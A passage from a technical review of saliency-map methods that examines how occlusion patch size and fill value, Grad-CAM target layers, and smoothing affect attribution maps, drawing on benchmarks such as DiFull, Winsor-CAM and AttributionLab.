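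If $w$ is larger than $p$, no spacing satisfies the condition. If the redundant pixels had been 5 and 8, a patch of 2 would have given a blank map even at a spacing of 1. Finer spacing doesn't compensate for a patch that is too large either. In the last row of the table, the map peaks at the right pair, but the heat extends over six pixels instead of four.

### When the evidence adds up

The best patch size is different if the pixels contribute separately. In a second example constructed for this report, pixels 5 and 6 each add 0.5 to the output, and covering either one removes its share. A patch of 2 with a spacing of 2 now gives 0.5 to each of pixels 4 to 7, so the two pixels that matter look the same as their neighbours. With a spacing of 1 and averaging, the same four pixels get 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25. This ranks the pixels correctly but still gives some weight to pixels 4 and 7, which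 contribute nothing. A patch of one pixel would be exact here, giving 0.5 to each of the two pixels and zero elsewhere, but it would have found nothing in the first example.

So the right patch size depends on how the network combines evidence, which is part of what the user wants to learn from the map.

If the output is the sum of separate contributions from each pixel, averaging over a larger patch at a spacing of 1 gives a smoothed copy of the one-pixel map, multiplied by a constant. Zintgraf and colleagues tried several patch sizes on AlexNet and noted that the maps were not simple averages of one another. This suggests that the network was not simply adding up its pixels, though their fill also changed with the patch, which could account for some of the difference. They were surprised that removing a single pixel had a measurable effect on the classifier, but the signs in the one-pixel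 maps were hard to interpret, and they settled on a patch of 10 pixels.

Real networks therefore respond to small patches more than the strip does. Even so, Bansal and colleagues got blank maps when the patch was much smaller than the object. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, by Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017), shows an image whose map concentrates on the main subject only when the patches are larger.

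### Interactions inside a patch

The difference between the two strips is an interaction, an effect that pixels have jointly and that their separate effects do not account for. Let $x_5$ be 1 if pixel 5 is visible and 0 if it is covered, and likewise for $x_6$. The output of the first strip is then

$$f = x_5 + x_6 - x_5x_6$$

The last term is the interaction, which cancels the loss when only one of the two pixels is occluded. The second strip's output, $0.5x_5 + 0.5x_6$, has no interaction term.

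*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves a general version for patches that don't overlap. A patch's score is the sum of its pixels' own effects and all the interactions among pixels inside it, and every pixel in the patch gets the whole sum. This is why pixels 4 and 7 are marked in the third row of the table. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) treats giving every pixel the whole sum as an error in the method, because a pixel can get credit for an interaction it isn't part of.

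A small patch avoids this error but makes the opposite one. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) objects that removing one element at a time ignores how the elements depend on each other, and suggests the Shapley value as one remedy. This rule from game theory divides a joint result by averaging what each pixel adds when it is revealed, over every possible order. In the first strip, whichever of the two pixels appears first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5, whereas one-pixel occlusion gives both zero.

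*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes occlusion as an estimate of the Shapley value from a single comparison, made with everything outside the patch visible. It says the estimate is unbiased if the features inside the patch are independent of those outside. That can only be right if "independent" means that the features do not interact in their effect on the output. Even if the colours of pixels 5 and 6 were statistically unrelated across all the strips in a dataset, one-pixel occlusion would still give both a score of zero.

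Computing exact Shapley values for 196 patches would require trying all $2^{196}$ combinations, so researchers approximate the values with methods that have their own settings.

### What the fill value adds

The program can't delete pixels, because the network needs a number in every position. In *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, Gevaert and Saeys (2024) define a method of this kind by three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to explain, and how to summarise the results. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) points out that a user who sets features to zero is defining what counts as missing information.

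The occlusion formula shows how the fill enters the map. For the same patch and two fill values, $b$ and $b'$, the scores differ by

$$R_b - R_{b'} = f(x_{b'}) - f(x_b)$$

where $x_b$ is the image with fill $b$ in the patch. The output on the original image cancels out, so the difference comes only from how the network reacts to the two fills. Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 0.8 for "bus", and a patch lands on empty sky that has no bearing on the label. With a grey fill the score stays at 0.8 and the patch gets zero. A black fill might look like a window and raise the score to 0.9. The patch then gets −0.1, and the map shows the sky as evidence against a bus. If the fill had the same effect everywhere, all the scores would shift together and the order of the pixels would not change. In a photograph, the effect will usually depend on what surrounds the patch.

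Occlusion can also miss evidence that resembles the fill. Chen and colleagues filled their patches with zeros, which hardly changed the recording during an interruption, a fault in which the voltage drops almost to zero. On average, 34% of the map's total score fell within the true interval for interruptions, compared with 58% for sags, in which the voltage drops less. They attribute the weak result for interruptions to the fill.

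Most image pipelines subtract the average colour of the training images before the photograph enters the network. A fill of 0 applied after this step is grey, according to a comment in the PyTorch tutorial, but a fill of 0 applied before it is black. Captum and Xplique both use 0 by default. If a paper reports only a fill of 0, the colour is unclear unless the paper also states whether the fill was applied before or after the subtraction.

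Even a fill that resembles no label can be a problem, because a photograph with a flat square in it is as unlike the network's training images as the half-deleted photographs of a deletion test. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of explanation methods for tissue slides, that zeros or a solid colour leave artefacts that look nothing like tissue and distort the map. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that replaces the grey square with random pixel values. This removes the flat surface, but the image is still unlike the training images.

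Researchers disagree about whether a fill should look natural. *Small Language Models for Tabular Data* (2022), which occludes characters in rows of data, recommends a character that never occurs in the dataset, so that the fill adds no unwanted information. A familiar character could turn one valid date into another, although the network has not been trained on an unfamiliar one. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, mentions the opposite approach for images, where a generative model fills the gap with plausible content.

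In a related method, Zintgraf and colleagues replaced each patch with 10 samples from a statistical model that predicts the patch from the surrounding pixels, then averaged the network's outputs. The resulting maps concentrated more on the object than maps made by filling the patch with pieces of other photographs. Using 10 samples also required ten times as many network runs as using one. With patches of 10 pixels at every position of a 224-pixel image, the method needs about 462,000 runs. In 2017, one image took them 30 minutes with GoogLeNet and 70 with VGG.

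A natural fill also changes what the score measures. As Zintgraf and colleagues explain, a pixel gets a high score with such a fill only if it matters to the label and is hard to predict from its neighbours. Suppose the network's output depended only on pixel 5 of the strip, but pixel 6 always had the same colour as pixel 5. A one-pixel patch with a fixed fill of another colour could reveal that the network uses pixel 5. A fill predicted from the neighbours would copy the colour back from pixel 6, so pixel 5 would get a score of zero. A two-pixel patch could cover both pixels, and the score would then depend on how well pixels 4 and 7 predict them.

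## Experiments that apply Grad-CAM at different layers

The formulas for Grad-CAM suggest that a shallower target layer gives a finer map that is less specific to the label. The earliest experiments checked this by eye. In an appendix to their 2016 paper, Selvaraju and colleagues compared maps for the label "tiger cat" at different layers of AlexNet and VGG-16. The deepest layer often gave the best-looking map, and the maps got worse at shallower layers. They attributed this to shallow layers having smaller receptive fields and picking out local features for the next layers to use.

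The appendix also covers a 200-layer ResNet, where the maps got worse in steps at earlier layers. Grad-CAM located a cat and a dog correctly throughout the last stage (set of blocks) but failed in earlier stages, whose feature maps have a different size. The 18-layer and 50-layer versions behaved similarly. In a ResNet-based model that answers questions about images, most neighbouring layers gave similar maps, and the larger changes came where the feature maps shrink. If this pattern holds generally, a ResNet user loses little by picking a neighbouring layer in the same stage but much more by moving to an earlier stage.

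In 2019, Rebuffi and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps at five depths in VGG-16 and got usable ones only at the last two. They again used the label "tiger cat", with a photograph that also shows a dog. Their own method, NormGrad, gave readable maps at all five depths. At each position, it multiplies the overall size of the activations by that of the gradients, without averaging over positions. Both methods start from the same activations and gradients, so Grad-CAM's averaging is probably part of the reason it fails at shallow layers. However, the basic version of NormGrad marked the dog along with the cat, so a readable map from a shallow layer may still not be specific to the label.

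Both comparisons use a few images and give no scores for individual layers. They help explain why the last convolutional layer became the usual choice, but they can't show how much worse the other layers are.

### Scores for every layer of an engine model

In 2023, Solís-Martín and colleagues scored Grad-CAM at every convolutional layer of a network that predicts an aircraft engine's remaining useful life, the number of cycles it can still run before it fails. The data come from N-CMAPSS, a dataset of simulated engines that run from a healthy state to failure. Each input is a grid of 20 series, such as fuel flow, fan speed and several temperatures, over 160 time steps. The network, which came third in a 2021 data challenge, has four blocks of four convolutional layers, followed by two fully connected layers, and about 1.5 million parameters.

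The researchers computed maps for 256 inputs kept out of training and averaged the results on eight measures. One measure, identity, is whether the same input always gets the same map. Grad-CAM has no random step, so it always scores 1 on this measure. The table describes the other seven measures and how each changed as the target layer moved deeper.

| Measure | What it computes | Trend with depth |
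|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | Area under the error curve when zeros replace the values, most relevant first | Falls |
| Stability | Rank correlation between the distances separating inputs and the distances separating their maps | Falls |
| Separability | Whether different inputs get different maps | Falls |
| Coherence | Absolute difference between the error on the full input and the error with only the important values left | Falls |
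| Completeness | Error with only the important values left, divided by the error on the full input | Rises |
| Congruency | Standard deviation of coherence across inputs | Rises |
| Acumen | How far the important values drop in the ranking after the researchers perturb them | Rises |

A value counts as important if its saliency exceeds 1.5 times the standard deviation of the map's scores, with at most 100 of an input's 3,200 values counted. The researchers remove a value by setting it to zero. They had already rescaled every series to an average of zero, so a removed value takes on its series' average.

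Solís-Martín and colleagues got their best overall result at the second layer and concluded that the last layer, the usual choice for images, was not the best one here. They don't explain how they weighted the measures, and which layer is best depends on that weighting. A shallow layer suits someone who wants similar inputs to get similar maps, because stability is higher there. Deep layers do better on acumen, which tests whether a map stops marking a reading after the researchers have wiped it. At the second layer, Grad-CAM scored 0.435 on acumen, slightly below the roughly 0.5 that a random reordering of the values would give.

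Some measures that favour shallow layers are weak evidence of faithfulness. Stability and separability don't involve the network's output, so a "saliency map" that copied the input would score perfectly on both. Feature maps near the input tend to resemble it more than deep ones do, and this alone could make shallow layers look more stable.

Selectivity comes closer to measuring faithfulness, since it works like a deletion test. Solís-Martín and colleagues suggest that it falls with depth because deep layers mark large groups of values at once, and a group that is important as a whole can include unimportant values. If so, some of the fall is due to the coarseness of deep maps, which may still mark the right region.

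It isn't clear whether high or low values of coherence and congruency are better. The researchers treat the highest values as the best. But by their definition, coherence is zero when keeping only the important values leaves the network's error unchanged, which is what a good map should achieve. Congruency is the spread of coherence, and a small spread would normally be better too. If low values are better for both, coherence favours deep layers and congruency favours shallow ones, the reverse of the researchers' reading. Four measures would still favour shallow layers and three deep ones.

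The scores at the chosen layer are also less clear-cut than the paper's summary suggests. Grad-CAM had the highest value on five of the eight measures, but on identity and separability it shared a perfect score with several other methods. Its completeness score of 0.947, which the researchers describe as close to the maximum, was the lowest of the 13 variants compared, although the highest was only 1.017.

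The best result came from a modified version of Grad-CAM. The researchers added two terms to the channel weights. One averages the gradient over time within each series, and the other averages it over all the series at each moment. They multiplied each term by factors from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the best result used 0.9 for the first and 0 for the second. A different layer might have performed best with both factors at 0, which gives ordinary Grad-CAM.

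Another reason this result may not apply to image classifiers is that the engine model's convolutional layers use the tanh function, which can produce negative activations. Selvaraju and colleagues used feature maps taken after a ReLU, which contain no negative values. In the engine model, a negative activation multiplied by a negative channel weight counts as positive evidence, which can't happen after a ReLU. The more recent studies below use photographs, medical images and wafer maps rather than engine data.

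### Combining the maps from all layers

*Winsor-CAM* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes a Grad-CAM map at every convolutional layer, stretches the maps to a common size and adds them together with a weight for each layer. The weight is based on the average of the layer's channel weights, and layers whose average is zero or negative are dropped. The method then caps the largest layer weights (Winsorization) so that a few layers can't dominate the sum. The user sets the cap as a percentile. At 0, all the remaining layers count equally, and at 100 the cap has no effect.

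Wall and colleagues compared Winsor-CAM with Grad-CAM at the final convolutional layer and with a plain average of the maps from all layers. They fine-tuned six networks pretrained on ImageNet, using PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs that contained only one kind of object. The test set had 928 images. The table shows results from the version of the paper that a journal accepted in 2026, for the images that each network classified correctly. Overlap is again the shared area divided by the combined area, so higher is better. For deletion, lower is better.

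| Network | Overlap, final layer | Overlap, plain average | Overlap, Winsor-CAM | Deletion, final layer | Deletion, plain average | Deletion, Winsor-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.354 | 0.334 | 0.386 | 0.320 | 0.311 | 0.264 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.390 | 0.428 | 0.468 | 0.242 | 0.207 | 0.197 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.374 | 0.370 | 0.404 | 0.355 | 0.315 | 0.314 |
| VGG16 | 0.367 | 0.348 | 0.389 | 0.291 | 0.224 | 0.196 |
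| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.398 | 0.280 | 0.391 | 0.364 | 0.419 | 0.324 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.314 | 0.308 | 0.350 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.303 |

The final layer did better than the plain average on overlap in five of the six networks, but worse on deletion in five of the six. As with the engine model, the better choice depends on the measure. Wall and colleagues write that the final layer does worse on overlap, but in these results that is true only of DenseNet121, the network they used for most of their further analyses.

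The Winsor-CAM columns have an unfair advantage over the others. For every image, the researchers tried 11 thresholds and kept the best score on each measure, but they scored the final layer and the plain average only once. They present the Winsor-CAM result as an upper bound that simulates a user adjusting the threshold for each image. But if a user adjusts the map to fit the object, a good fit is not evidence that the network relied on the object.

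They also report Winsor-CAM's scores on DenseNet121 with one threshold for all images. Overlap ranged from 0.441 to 0.445, still above the plain average's 0.428. Insertion, where higher is better, ranged from 0.636 to 0.643, compared with 0.648 for the plain average. Deletion, where lower is better, ranged from 0.208 to 0.215, compared with 0.207. At every fixed threshold, Winsor-CAM did slightly worse than the plain average on these last two measures, which track the network's output. These gaps are tiny compared with the standard deviation between images, which is about 0.2.

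Winsor-CAM users don't have to choose a single layer, but they do have to set the threshold. The threshold hardly affects the average overlap, though Wall and colleagues found that its best value often differs substantially between images. Users also have to choose between two ways of computing a layer's importance and decide which layers to include. For EfficientNet-B0, for example, the researchers left out the convolutions that only mix channels, because including them would have skewed the layer weights.

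### The same comparison on medical images

Wall and colleagues repeated the comparison on PolypGen, a set of endoscopy images with outlines of polyps. On both datasets, they also varied how many of DenseNet121's layers they included. DenseNet121 has four groups of layers called dense blocks. The table gives the overlap for a plain average of the layers in each row.

| Layers included | Photographs | Polyp images |
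|---|---|---|
| Final convolutional layer only | 0.390 | 0.313 |
| Last dense block | 0.425 | 0.341 |
| Last two dense blocks | 0.419 | 0.293 |
| Last three dense blocks | 0.424 | 0.273 |
| All layers | 0.428 | 0.265 |

On photographs, nearly all the improvement came from the last dense block. The feature maps in that block are all 7 by 7 cells for a 224-pixel image, so finer resolution can't explain the improvement. It may instead come from DenseNet's design, in which each layer adds a few feature maps to a growing stack and the classifier receives the whole stack. The last convolution contributes only 32 of the stack's 1,024 feature maps. If the researchers targeted that convolution alone, their final-layer map left out most of what the classifier received, and averaging over the block restored some of it.

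On polyp images, the overlap fell steadily as Wall and colleagues added earlier blocks to the last one. They think this is because high-level features matter more in medical images. With only one medical dataset, it's hard to tell whether this is the cause or whether other differences are, such as the kind of object or the training procedure.

The scores that track the output are harder to interpret because they conflict. On correctly classified polyp images, the final layer scored better than the plain average on deletion in all six networks, but worse on insertion in five of them. The disagreement is largest for ResNet50. Its final-layer map had an overlap of only 0.081 with the polyps, compared with 0.266 for the plain average, yet its deletion score was much better, at 0.360 against 0.786. Its insertion score was worse, at 0.734 against 0.918.

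One possible explanation is that ResNet50 relies on something outside the polyps. Another is the black fill, which the researchers used for these images because blurred regions can look like polyps. They warn that insertion and deletion are less dependable here than on photographs. Someone using deletion to choose a target layer for this network would reach the opposite conclusion from someone using overlap or insertion.

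### Target layers in vision transformers

A vision transformer represents each patch of the image as a list of numbers called a token. ViT-B/16, a common version, divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and keeps that grid from the first block to the last. The Grad-CAM map therefore has the same resolution at every target layer, unlike in most convolutional networks, but the tokens have exchanged more information by the later layers.

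The usual Grad-CAM target in a vision transformer is a normalisation layer in the last block, which rescales the numbers in each token. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* uses this target for both ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/16, and its methods section lists no other. Its Grad-CAM scores therefore depend on a conventional choice of layer that the study does not test.

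The exact position of the layer matters in a vision transformer, so it would be worth testing. In a standard vision transformer, the classifier reads only an extra token called the class token, and tokens exchange information only during attention steps. After the last attention step, changing a patch's token can't change the score, so its gradient is zero. Grad-CAM can therefore show which patches matter when applied at a normalisation layer before that step, but not after it.

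The study calls its target layer "layernorm_after". In Hugging Face's vision transformer, the layer with that name comes after the attention step. If the study used that version with the usual class token, Grad-CAM's channel weights could come only from the class token, and the map would highlight patch tokens that no longer affected the score.

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) mostly avoid this problem in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. They trained four networks to recognise defect patterns on maps of semiconductor wafers. For ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, they used Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights from all layers and needs no target layer. They used Grad-CAM for two convolutional networks and for Swin-Tiny, a transformer whose feature maps shrink in stages like those of a convolutional network.

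For an input of 64 by 64 pixels, Swin-Tiny's four stages have feature maps 16, 8, 4 and 2 cells wide. Researchers usually apply Grad-CAM to the last stage, which here gives a map made from only four numbers, while ViT-Tiny has 256 patch tokens. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the Swin-Tiny map is coarse, but they chose the last stage because it keeps a spatial layout that Grad-CAM can use.

In a deletion test that filled pixels with zeros, where lower scores are better, Attention Rollout scored 0.211 on ViT-Tiny, and Grad-CAM scored between 0.432 and 0.525 on the other three networks. RISE, which doesn't use the network's layers, scored about 0.1 on all four, so most of the gap seems to come from the explanation methods rather than the networks. Jia and colleagues argue that a method works better when it matches how the network reads its own features. At least for Swin-Tiny, resolution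 could also explain part of the gap, and an earlier target layer would have given Grad-CAM a finer grid. The order of the networks reversed when Jia and colleagues filled the pixels with a blurred copy of the image instead of zeros.

Neither paper's main comparison tests the customary target layer for vision transformers. Jia and colleagues also designed an experiment on ViT-Tiny that separates the effect of reading attention directly from the effect of using several layers. This experiment is meant to explain why Attention Rollout does well, not to determine which normalisation layer Grad-CAM should use.

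## Tests in which some image regions cannot affect the output

Much of the evidence for using a late target layer comes from comparing saliency maps with the outlines of objects. These comparisons assume that the network bases its answer on the object, so they can't show which layer is right. For example, if a network recognises boats partly by the water around them, a map that covers only the hull gets a better localisation score than a faithful map that also highlights the water. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes a similar point about CAM.

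A high localisation score can also be partly luck. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of 13 explanation methods on eight networks, uses the pointing game with a box around each object. On its images, a random point would land inside the box 61% of the time. The benchmark therefore also measures how much of the map falls inside the object's exact outline. This is stricter, but it still assumes that the network uses only the object.

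In 2022, Rao and colleagues avoided this assumption by building inputs in which some regions cannot affect the score. Any saliency in those regions must be an error, whatever the network has learned.

### The grid pointing game

They started from the grid pointing game, an existing test that joins photographs of different classes into a grid. In their version, four photographs form a 2 by 2 grid that is 448 pixels wide. The network computes the score for one of the four labels, and the saliency map should highlight the photograph with that label. Let $S_i$ be the sum of the positive saliency values inside photograph $i$. The photograph's localisation score is its share of the total over the whole grid:

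$$\text{score}_i = \frac{S_i}{S_1 + S_2 + \cdots + S_{n^2}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of photographs along each side of the grid. The score is 1 if all the positive saliency lies in the correct photograph. A uniform map scores $1/n^2$, which is 0.25 for a 2 by 2 grid. If a map has no positive values, the researchers set its score to 0.

The target is a whole photograph, so a map can highlight the water around a boat without lowering its score. The researchers used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 0.99 confidence, so each should contain strong evidence for its own label and little for the other three.

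This doesn't always work. One of the grids contains two breeds of dog, which the network classifies correctly when they are shown separately. In the grid, features of the second dog also affect the score for the first breed. A map that highlights both dogs loses points, even though it may correctly show what the network used.

### Disconnecting the photographs

To rule this out, Rao and colleagues built a second test, DiFull, in which the network processes each photograph separately up to the last convolutional layer. Each photograph then gets its own copy of the classification head, the layers that turn feature maps into scores, with no connections to the other three photographs. The score for the top left photograph can therefore depend only on that photograph.

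A connection with a weight of zero has no influence on the output, but covering the other photographs with a fill value would not give the same guarantee. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) point out in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* that a covered patch can still influence a network through its shape and position.

In the DiFull grids, the top left and bottom right photographs show the same class, but only one of them affects the score under study. A method that highlights everything resembling the class will mark both, including the one that has no effect on the score.

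DiPart, a milder version of DiFull, separates the classification heads but lets the convolutional layers process the whole grid, so receptive fields near a boundary can include part of the neighbouring photograph. Its results were very similar to DiFull's.

Rao and colleagues ran each test on VGG11 and ResNet18, both trained on ImageNet, and produced 2,000 maps per method. The maps came from all four positions in 500 grids for the grid pointing game, and from the two matching corners of 1,000 grids for DiFull. The researchers applied every method at the same three depths, splitting the network at the target layer as described earlier. At the later depths, occlusion covers cells of the feature maps instead of pixels.

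| Depth | VGG11 | ResNet18 | Occlusion patch | Occlusion spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Image | Image | 16 | 8 |
| Middle | Fifth convolutional layer | End of second stage | 5 | 2 |
| Final | Eighth convolutional layer | End of fourth stage | 5 | 2 |

### Results at the same layer

Two of the gradient methods show how much the layer matters. Gradient × Input multiplies each value by its gradient. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a baseline, such as an all-zero input, to the real input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the real input and the baseline.

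When Rao and colleagues applied these two methods to pixels in the grid pointing game, positive saliency was nearly as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it. At the final layer, both methods localised about as well as Grad-CAM. A comparison of Grad-CAM at the last layer with gradient methods at the pixels may therefore reflect the choice of layer more than the choice of method.

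For ResNet18, the match follows almost entirely from the formulas. Input-times-gradient at the final layer is HiResCAM without the ReLU, and omitting the ReLU doesn't change the score, which counts only positive values. As explained earlier, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give the same map at that layer. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline also gives this map because the gradient is constant along the path. VGG11 is more informative because it has several fully connected layers after the last convolution.

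Moving to the final layer doesn't help every method. The plain gradient is the same in every cell of ResNet18's final layer, so its map is flat and scores 0.25 in the grid pointing game for every image. RISE did poorly at all depths. Its random masks often cover parts of several photographs, so some of the attribution goes to pixels in the wrong photograph. The researchers used 1,000 masks and got similar results with 6,000 in a subset of the experiments.

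Grad-CAM did worst at the input, where it highlighted edges in all four photographs and its median score was below 0.25. In the 2023 study, Rao and colleagues repeated the test at every depth of seven convolutional networks, including VGG19 and ResNet152. Integrated Gradients and input-times-gradient improved steadily with depth, while Grad-CAM stayed poor until close to the final layer. A user who applies Grad-CAM at a much earlier layer to get a finer map can therefore expect to lose most of its ability to distinguish the photographs.

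On DiFull, Integrated Gradients and input-times-gradient score almost perfectly at every depth, because the gradient is zero in the disconnected photographs. The small losses at later layers come from stretching the map, which spreads some heat across the boundaries. For these methods, the DiFull results give no reason to prefer a late layer. The evidence for doing so comes from the grid pointing game, where the other photographs can affect the output.

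### Why Grad-CAM marks the disconnected photograph

At the final layer, Grad-CAM scores lower on DiFull than in the grid pointing game because it highlights both photographs of the repeated class. This happens because Grad-CAM averages gradients over the whole feature map. In ResNet18, the gradients are constant over the top left quarter of each map and zero elsewhere, so each channel's weight is a quarter of its gradient in the connected part. This factor is the same for every channel and makes no difference once the saliency map is rescaled. However, Grad-CAM then applies the weights to all four photographs, including the disconnected one of the same class. If both photographs of that class produce equally strong activations, the localisation score can't exceed about 0.5.

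LayerCAM keeps a separate weight for each position and does not have this problem. Of the methods compared in the VGG experiments by Taimeskhanov and colleagues described earlier, only HiResCAM left the unseen region blank.

Averaging is harmless at the last convolutional layer of an ordinary ResNet18, so the problem shown by DiFull is a concern for earlier target layers and for networks whose later layers treat positions differently. Rao and colleagues note that this problem could matter in practice when a network has learned to rely on one fixed part of the image.

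### Occlusion at later layers

Covering a disconnected photograph can't change the score, so occlusion should do well on DiFull. It is nearly perfect at the input but less accurate at later layers. The errors come from patches that cover part of the connected photograph and part of a disconnected one, because occlusion attributes the drop in score to the whole patch.

These errors take up more of the map at later layers. At the input of ResNet18, each photograph is 224 pixels wide, and a patch of 16 with a spacing of 8 extends at most 8 pixels into the next photograph, less than 4% of its width. At the final layer, each photograph is only 7 cells wide, and a patch of 5 with a spacing of 2 can extend 4 cells into the next one, more than half its width.

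Rao and colleagues conclude that occlusion's performance is sensitive to its settings and that users must trade it off against computation. Their explanation of the slip is convincing, but the experiment doesn't measure how sensitive occlusion is to patch size or spacing alone, because the layer changed at the same time. Occlusion takes much more computation at the input, where their settings require 3,025 occluded runs per map by the formula given earlier. At the final layer of ResNet18, they require 25, and each run involves only the last part of the network.

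Choosing a patch size by its DiFull score would be a mistake. If each patch covered exactly one photograph and the spacing equalled the patch width, no patch would cross a boundary. Occlusion would then score a perfect 1 whenever covering the connected photograph lowered the output score. But the map would consist of only four numbers, one per photograph, and would not show which part of the photograph mattered.

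For every method in the test, DiFull can expose heat in places that had no influence, but it can't confirm that heat inside the right photograph is on the right pixels. In their 2023 study, Rao and colleagues call good localisation on DiFull necessary but not sufficient for a good method.

### How smoothing changes the ranking

Input-times-gradient and Integrated Gradients do badly at the input partly because their maps are noisy. Rao and colleagues smoothed the finished maps with a Gaussian kernel, which replaces each pixel's value with a weighted average of the values around it. They tried kernel widths from 9 to 257 pixels.

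On VGG11, wider smoothing kernels improved localisation in the grid pointing game. With a kernel 257 pixels wide, Integrated Gradients at the input scored higher than Grad-CAM at the final layer, although it had scored lower without smoothing. This kernel is wider than each photograph in the grid, so the smoothed map keeps little of the fine detail that people usually want from a map at the input. DiFull scores fell slightly because smoothing moves some attribution across the boundaries between photographs.

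Smoothing probably works because positive and negative values cancel. In networks built from ReLUs and linear layers, the input-times-gradient values add up to the output score, apart from constant terms. A local average therefore approximates a region's net contribution. In the smoothed maps, positive values are concentrated in the right photograph and negative ones outside it.

The benefit of smoothing depends on the network for input-times-gradient. Wider kernels did not systematically improve this method on ResNet18. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, which centres a layer's values around zero during training and so makes their signs less informative. They tested a version of VGG11 with batch normalisation, and smoothing did not systematically improve input-times-gradient there either. Smoothing improved Integrated Gradients on both VGG11 and ResNet18.

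The researchers also checked whether the smoothed maps at the input score well on the same images as Grad-CAM at the final layer. The table gives the rank correlation between the two methods' localisation scores in the grid pointing game, which doesn't measure whether the maps agree pixel by pixel.

| Method and network | No smoothing | Width 33 | Width 65 | Width 129 | Width 257 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
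| Integrated Gradients, VGG11 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients, ResNet18 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Input-times-gradient, VGG11 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Input-times-gradient, ResNet18 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Agreement with Grad-CAM peaks at a kernel width of 65 or 129, while localisation on VGG11 was still improving at 257. The 2023 study lists "no selection of hyperparameters" as one advantage that smoothing has over SmoothGrad. This seems inconsistent with these results, in which the kernel width determines whether Integrated Gradients ranks above or below Grad-CAM.

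The 2023 study found that another setting, $\gamma$, is decisive in layer-wise relevance propagation. In one common form of the method, $\gamma$ gives extra weight to positive contributions as the score passes backwards. On VGG19 and ResNet152, values up to 0.01 localised poorly, especially at the input. Higher values, including the commonly used 0.25, did well at every depth. The researchers think this is because a high $\gamma$ carries the signs at the final layer through to the input, so the input map keeps the final layer's good localisation.

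This method can score well on DiFull and still assign relevance to image regions that cannot affect the output. Rao and colleagues added a layer in which two sums over the disconnected photographs cancel out. The layer left the network's output unchanged for every input, but the version of the method that follows only positive contributions then assigned almost all the relevance to the disconnected photographs.

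### A network with weights set by hand

To check whether a saliency map highlights the right region, researchers need to know which pixels the network uses. Training the network on artificial images isn't enough to establish this. *AttributionLab* describes a network trained on two images, each with one object in the centre and another at the edge. The network classified both images correctly but did no better than chance when shown only the central objects, so it had learned to use only the objects at the edge.

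The researchers set a network's weights by hand. In the main experiment, the network counts the pixels of several known colours and picks the most common colour. Each image has four patches of coloured pixels on a nearly black background, which has a value of 20 in each colour channel. Pixels of the winning colour are evidence for the label, pixels of the other colours are evidence against it, and background pixels have no effect.

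A map passes if its F1 score is at least 0.5. This score combines precision, the share of the map's heat that lies on relevant pixels, with recall, how fully the map covers those pixels. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients passed when the fill value or baseline was the true background colour, but failed when it was pure black, which looks almost the same as the true colour to a person.

The network's design explains the difference. To imitate how trained networks behave on unfamiliar inputs, the team added channels that respond to any colour outside the known set and feed into the later layers through random connections. A black patch activates these channels, so the score changes even if the patch covers only background. The experiment shows that a small error in the fill can ruin a map, but it can't show how strongly a trained network would react, because the team built this reaction into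 the network. They also found that maps of a trained VGG16 highlighted different objects when the baseline changed, though they had no ground truth for that network.

LIME's results depended on which of three methods was used to segment the image. It failed at the 0.5 threshold with the Felzenszwalb algorithm and at a stricter threshold of 0.6 with Quickshift. It passed at both with Segment Anything, a large pretrained segmentation model. LIME gives every pixel in a segment the same value, so its map can't be accurate if a segment mixes relevant and irrelevant pixels.

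Grad-CAM passed the test on evidence for the label, against a ground truth blurred to allow for its coarse maps. The experiment used one fixed layer for Grad-CAM and one patch size and spacing for occlusion, so its results don't show which values are best. For occlusion, the best patch size follows from the design, because the network's raw score for a colour is a count of that colour's pixels. A one-pixel patch with the correct fill would mark those pixels exactly. The experiment's five-pixel patch also credits background pixels between them.

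The team also used the known answers to check insertion and deletion scores. They ranked eight methods by F1 score and compared this with the rankings from the two tests, which used black as the fill. The rank correlation was 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion. In a second version, labelled as free of the reaction to unseen colours, the correlations were 0.42 and 0.61. It's unclear how much of this improvement comes from removing the reaction, because the F1 scores in the second version use a different ground truth, which includes evidence against the label. The paper's appendix also reports that the second network still responds to unseen colours.

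## Experiments that vary the size and spacing of perturbations

In 2020, Bansal and colleagues measured how much patch size alone changes an occlusion map, along with the effects of several settings of other methods. The later work on DiFull and in *AttributionLab* does not isolate the effect of patch size.

Their seven methods were the input gradient, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, occlusion, LIME and Meaningful Perturbation. Meaningful Perturbation learns a mask that blurs part of the image. It adjusts the mask over a few hundred steps to find the smallest blurred area that brings the label's probability close to zero, and the final mask is the saliency map.

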